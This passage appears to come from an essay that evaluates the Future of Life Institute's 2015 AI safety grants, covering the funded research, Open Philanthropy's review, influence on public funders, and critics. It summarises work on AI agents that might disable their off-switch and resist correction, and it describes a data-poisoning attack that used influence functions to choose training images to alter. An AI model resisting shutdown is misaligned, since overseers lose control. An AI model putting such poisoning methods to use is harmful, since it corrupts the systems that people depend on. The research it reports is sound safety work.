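*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which credited a "Future of Life Research Award", presented a method of tracing a prediction back to the training examples behind it. Removing an example and retraining the system shows how that example affected the prediction, but repeating this for thousands of examples takes far too long. Koh and Liang instead estimated the effect using a technique from statistics that calculates how the system would respond if one example counted slightly more or less. Their estimates closely tracked the results of retraining, with a correlation of 0.86 even on a neural network that broke the method's mathematical assumptions.

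An attacker can use the same calculation to choose which training examples to tamper with. Koh and Liang altered the training images of a classifier that told dogs from fish, making changes too small to see. Changing one of the 1,800 images made the classifier mislabel a chosen test image in 57% of cases. Changing ten worked for all but one of the 591 test images they tried.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, also funded by FLI, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for a limit on the harm that tampering with training data can cause, because testing a defense against known attacks can't rule out a cleverer one. They studied a defender who discards training examples that look unusual for their category, and calculated an approximate upper limit on the error any attack could cause by adding examples that pass this filter.

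The results depended heavily on the data. When the attacker added bad examples equal to 30% of the original data, the limit on error was 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. No attack tested pushed the error above 4% in either task. But for judging whether film reviews were positive, adding just 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain thousands of different words, many of them irrelevant, which makes bad examples harder to detect.

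These figures assume the defender knows what a typical clean example looks like, but a real defender has to estimate this from data that may already contain bad examples. When Steinhardt and colleagues gave the defender only the tampered data, the error for handwritten digits rose to 40% when the attacker added 30% bad examples, though both sets of images stayed safe at 5% or less. The limits also don't apply to deep neural networks, because the proof covers only a simpler kind of training problem.

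### Foundations, forecasting and policy

Benja Fallenstein's project at MIRI took a different approach to the off-switch problem. Fallenstein and others had earlier tried to design a "corrigible" agent, one that doesn't resist correction, by changing the agent's goals. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this produced at best an agent that had no preference between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The new project's aims, according to the Future of Life Institute's page on the grants, included developing better models of corrigible agents and working out how an AI could find the things its goals refer to within its own model of the world. For example, an AI told to protect people might have a model that describes only particles, and would need to work out which particles make up a person.

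AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project, planned to study two questions about when advanced AI might arrive. The first was how much computing power it would take to match the brain. Before the grant, it had made a first estimate based on how quickly signals travel through the brain's network of connections. The second was whether AI might improve in a sudden jump, which AI Impacts investigated by collecting cases of abrupt progress in other technologies.

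Two other grants dealt with policy. Heather Roff, then at the University of Denver, studied what meaningful human control over autonomous weapons would involve. Bostrom's grant paid for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint Oxford and Cambridge project based at FHI. Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, after FHI's AI governance group had become an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

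## Did the program build the field of AI safety?

The grants probably helped AI safety grow as an academic subject, but it is hard to say by how much. Open Philanthropy reviewed them about halfway through and thought roughly a third of the projects were clearly promising. It also listed wider changes in government funding, press coverage and university research that the program might have helped bring about. Most of these have another likely cause, usually the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference or Stuart Russell's reputation.

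### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy gave its $1,186,000 largely to build the field by drawing people and legitimacy to it. It worried that rejecting talented applicants could put them off the subject. When it made the grant, it warned that it didn't expect to be able to judge confidently how well the projects were succeeding, because the full benefits would come from the field's long-term development.

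Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects a year and a half after they began, which dates the review to early 2017. The main ratings came from Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy. He had relatively low confidence in his ratings because Open Philanthropy hadn't evaluated the projects in depth. The review also leaves out most of the projects' names to avoid damaging anyone's reputation, so outsiders can't check the ratings against the research.

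| Projects | Open Philanthropy's opinion | Would they have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow | Not stated |
| 9 others | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself | Unlikely |
| 6 on policy and strategy | Probably not something it would have funded itself | Somewhat likely, for at least some |
| 8 from the effective altruism movement | Perhaps some minor benefit from association with the other projects | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
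| 2 for the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program, SPARC | Likely to be valuable | Not stated |

The groups may overlap, since a policy project could also come from the effective altruism movement. Even if they don't, they include only 29 of the 37 projects, so at least eight received no rating.

The six policy and strategy projects presumably include Nick Bostrom's center at Oxford. If so, the round's largest award went to a project that Open Philanthropy would probably have turned down, though it had looked at these six only briefly.

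The last column of the table is about counterfactual impact, the difference a grant made compared with what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher called Alice in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter on the funders of this research. If ten other teams are working on the same line of research, a grant to Alice may achieve little, however good her results are, because another team might have found them anyway. By this standard, the nine promising projects count strongly in the program's favor, and the eight from the effective altruism movement count for much less.

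Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its own money had achieved. About eight projects were below the funding line without its money, and their first-year reports suggested that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. But FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets. Open Philanthropy also thought its money had probably added relatively little to the wider benefits for the field, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. Howie Lempel, who had worked on the competition for Open Philanthropy, believed its involvement had been worth the money but was less sure that it had been worth his time.

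### Papers and workshops

According to FLI figures reported by Open Philanthropy, the program had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops by the time of the review. Open Philanthropy used these figures only as a rough guide to how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety.

The workshop figure includes events that grantees merely took part in, so it is weak evidence of what the grants made possible. Open Philanthropy singled out only one workshop as good for the field. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, ran it at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning with support from the program.

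The $6.7 million in awards works out to about $156,000 for each of the 43 papers, or about $112,000 if only the roughly $4.8 million that FLI had spent on grants by the end of 2016 is counted. Neither is a good measure of the cost per paper, because the grants still had more than a year to run, some of the money went to conferences and education, and many papers had several funders, as the one on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning did.

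A low cost per paper could even be a bad sign, because researchers who relabel their old work can publish sooner than those who must first learn an unfamiliar subject. The number of grantees who were new to AI safety and the number still working on it five years later would be more useful measures of field-building.

### Did public agencies follow?

FLI aimed its grants at work that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the US military's DARPA were unlikely to fund. If the program had led either agency to support such research, that would have been a large effect for a small competition.

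NSF is the better case. Its *Dear Colleague Letter* (28 August 2015) invited proposals for research on systems that can monitor themselves and recognize their own limits. The topics included measuring a system's uncertainty, ensuring that it behaves as expected after deployment, and changing its behavior when it doesn't. According to Open Philanthropy, an NSF program director had contacted Russell partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell had argued for including some language similar to FLI's request for proposals.

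NSF's letter is therefore connected to FLI through the open letter and Russell. The research FLI funded can't have played a part, because FLI made its first payments on 1 September, four days after the date of NSF's letter. The call's practical effect was also limited. NSF described it as "neither a special competition nor a new program", and applicants had to compete with everyone else for the existing budget.

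NSF later created a dedicated AI safety program. In its 2023 call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF wrote that AI systems were growing rapidly, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings. These developments are a more obvious reason for the program than a grant competition eight years earlier.

The evidence for an effect on DARPA is weaker. In August 2016, the agency invited proposals for AI systems that can explain their decisions, a problem that Manuela Veloso was already studying with an FLI grant. Open Philanthropy suggested that the call might be related to the interest and press attention around FLI's competition, but had no specific evidence for this. DARPA also had its own reasons. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) argued that the most effective machine learning systems were often the hardest to understand. An intelligence analyst, for example,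 needs to know why such a system made a recommendation before acting on it. DARPA also cited work on explaining AI systems from as early as 1975.

After seeing what happened at NSF, Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have somewhat more influence on public agencies than it had thought. It also had the impression that press coverage of AI risk had become more accurate and more sympathetic, but it didn't know how large the change was or whether the competition had contributed.

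### Russell's Berkeley center

In August 2016, Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to work on value alignment. Open Philanthropy gave it $5,555,550, about 16 times Russell's FLI grant and more than four-fifths of what FLI had awarded to all 37 projects. FLI and DARPA also funded it, according to *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016).

This is the strongest candidate for a large indirect effect of the grants. Russell told FLI that the work it had funded was "already leading to some surprising new ideas", and Conn gave cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an example of the work the center would do. FLI had therefore paid for early research in an area that Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, then took up. Open Philanthropy had also followed the grant competition closely and named Russell's project as one of several useful approaches to learning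 human values.

But Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the new grant had a lot to do with Russell himself. It considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation, and more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Russell was already a prominent advocate of safety research before FLI gave him any money, so a funder looking for a senior computer scientist to lead such a center would have had him near the top of its list. The FLI grant probably made the center easier to start, and perhaps helped it start sooner, but Russell might well have founded it anyway.

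### The open letter and the grants

Open Philanthropy's own interest in AI also came partly from FLI's open letter. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, changed his mind. In 2011, he had declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly because few people with relevant expertise endorsed its work. He later said that FLI's letter and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had led him to conclude that no established field had the relevant expertise on the risks of advanced AI.

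Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, more than three months before FLI chose its grantees. It later became the field's main funder, with $330 million in grants by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. That is nearly 50 times what FLI awarded in the first round. If the letter contributed even slightly to Open Philanthropy's decision, it may have done more for the field than the grants did.

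The grants paid researchers, which a letter couldn't do. Taillandier and colleagues quote a computer science professor who avoided AI safety because "I would stop getting funding" and couldn't support as many students. A researcher in that position might sign a letter and still be unable to do the research. The interviews about AI safety began in 2016, after FLI had started paying its grantees, so the program hadn't removed this obstacle for everyone.

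Other funders were also moving into the field. By the end of 2015, the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, had committed $15 million to research on beneficial AI, and Open Philanthropy began its own AI grant program in 2016. So without Musk's pledge, academic funding for AI safety would probably have arrived a year or two later. A delay of that length still matters in a young field, where an early grant may let a student start a doctorate on the subject instead of choosing another one.

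FLI's program also didn't by itself make AI safety a mainstream academic subject. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published about a decade after the first grants, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that most academics considered the field "very fringe" until quite recently. Interest has since grown, and applications to MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about 20-fold in three years. The 2015 grants mostly supported academics, but Transformer reports that much of the research has moved to AI companies and non-profits, which have more computing power and can work faster than universities.

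### Criticisms of the program

Open Philanthropy's worry about relabeled research matters most for field-building, because a relabeled project can produce good papers without adding anyone to the field. A broader definition of AI safety doesn't solve this problem. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Plenty of ordinary reliability research would qualify, but a grant for it still has no counterfactual impact if the work would have happened anyway.

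This criticism fits some projects better than others. Percy Liang's group could easily have studied tampered training data without FLI, since attacks on machine learning systems were already an established topic. The off-switch game is harder to describe as old work with a new name, because it is entirely about whether a machine will let people turn it off. Relabeling may also do some good if it leads a professor's students to take safety more seriously, but the program was meant to achieve much more.

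Other critics thought that talk of AI risk was harmful. In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who won 27% of a public vote among ten nominees. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public and so reduce support for AI research. In the award statement, he criticized Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" but not the grants, and he gave Musk credit for funding AI research, including work on safety (ITIF, 2016).

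Russell and FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had already replied when ITIF announced the nominees. They understood ITIF to be saying that long-term safety research was unnecessary and bad for funding. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) answered that researchers should start early because the hardest questions might take decades. They added that an accident could slow AI down more than safety research would, by damaging public confidence. They also pointed out that investment in AI had reached a record while the debate about its risks was intensifying.

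Tegmark and Russell both had a stake in the argument, since Tegmark ran FLI and Russell had its largest project grant. But they had the stronger case on funding, because alarm didn't drive away investment as ITIF had feared. The claim that safety research was premature has also held up poorly, as NSF's 2023 program shows. Atkinson's concern about frightening policymakers was more reasonable. Open Philanthropy itself saw some risk that attention to the field would lead to counterproductive regulation, though it expected grants like this one to reduce that risk on balance.

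Later critics have focused on who pays for the research. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk have formed a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge, sustained by online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its main example of funding is the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed in 2022. Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), that some computer science professors had taken this money as just another grant, without asking about the ideology behind it.

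Part of this criticism fits FLI's program too. One billionaire supplied most of the money, a small non-profit decided what counted as relevant, and most of the reviewers were anonymous. But the program was fairly broad. It paid for research on autonomous weapons, economics and machine ethics, and most of the grantees came from outside the effective altruism movement. Open Philanthropy had hoped for this variety because it thought nobody could yet know which approaches would matter.

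The criticism is stronger for the years that followed, when a single foundation, Open Philanthropy, provided so much of the funding. Campos and Schiff note that this allowed it to express its "strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways. FLI's competition played a small part in this by giving Open Philanthropy early experience of funding AI safety and bringing it into close contact with Dewey.

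### How the program compares with current funding

The Future of Life Institute's *Our work* lists the creation of the first AI safety grant program among the institute's proudest achievements. Funders have since run much larger programs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and has described its first grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

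| | FLI's first round (2015) | Alignment Project's first round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 300 | More than 800 |
| Teams invited to write full proposals | About 75 | 101 |
| Grants | 37 | 60 |
| Share of applicants funded | About 12% | Less than 8% |
| Money | $6.7 million awarded | £27 million available |

The £27 million is the project's total funding, and a second round is planned, so the first 60 grants may not use all of it. The total is roughly five times what FLI awarded in 2015, without adjusting for inflation. OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is slightly more than FLI's whole first round. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

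FLI's grants were large for their time, though small compared with these sums. By rough estimates, MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the two main organizations in the field, together spent a little under $2 million on AI safety in 2014. FLI's first round averaged about $2.2 million a year for three years.
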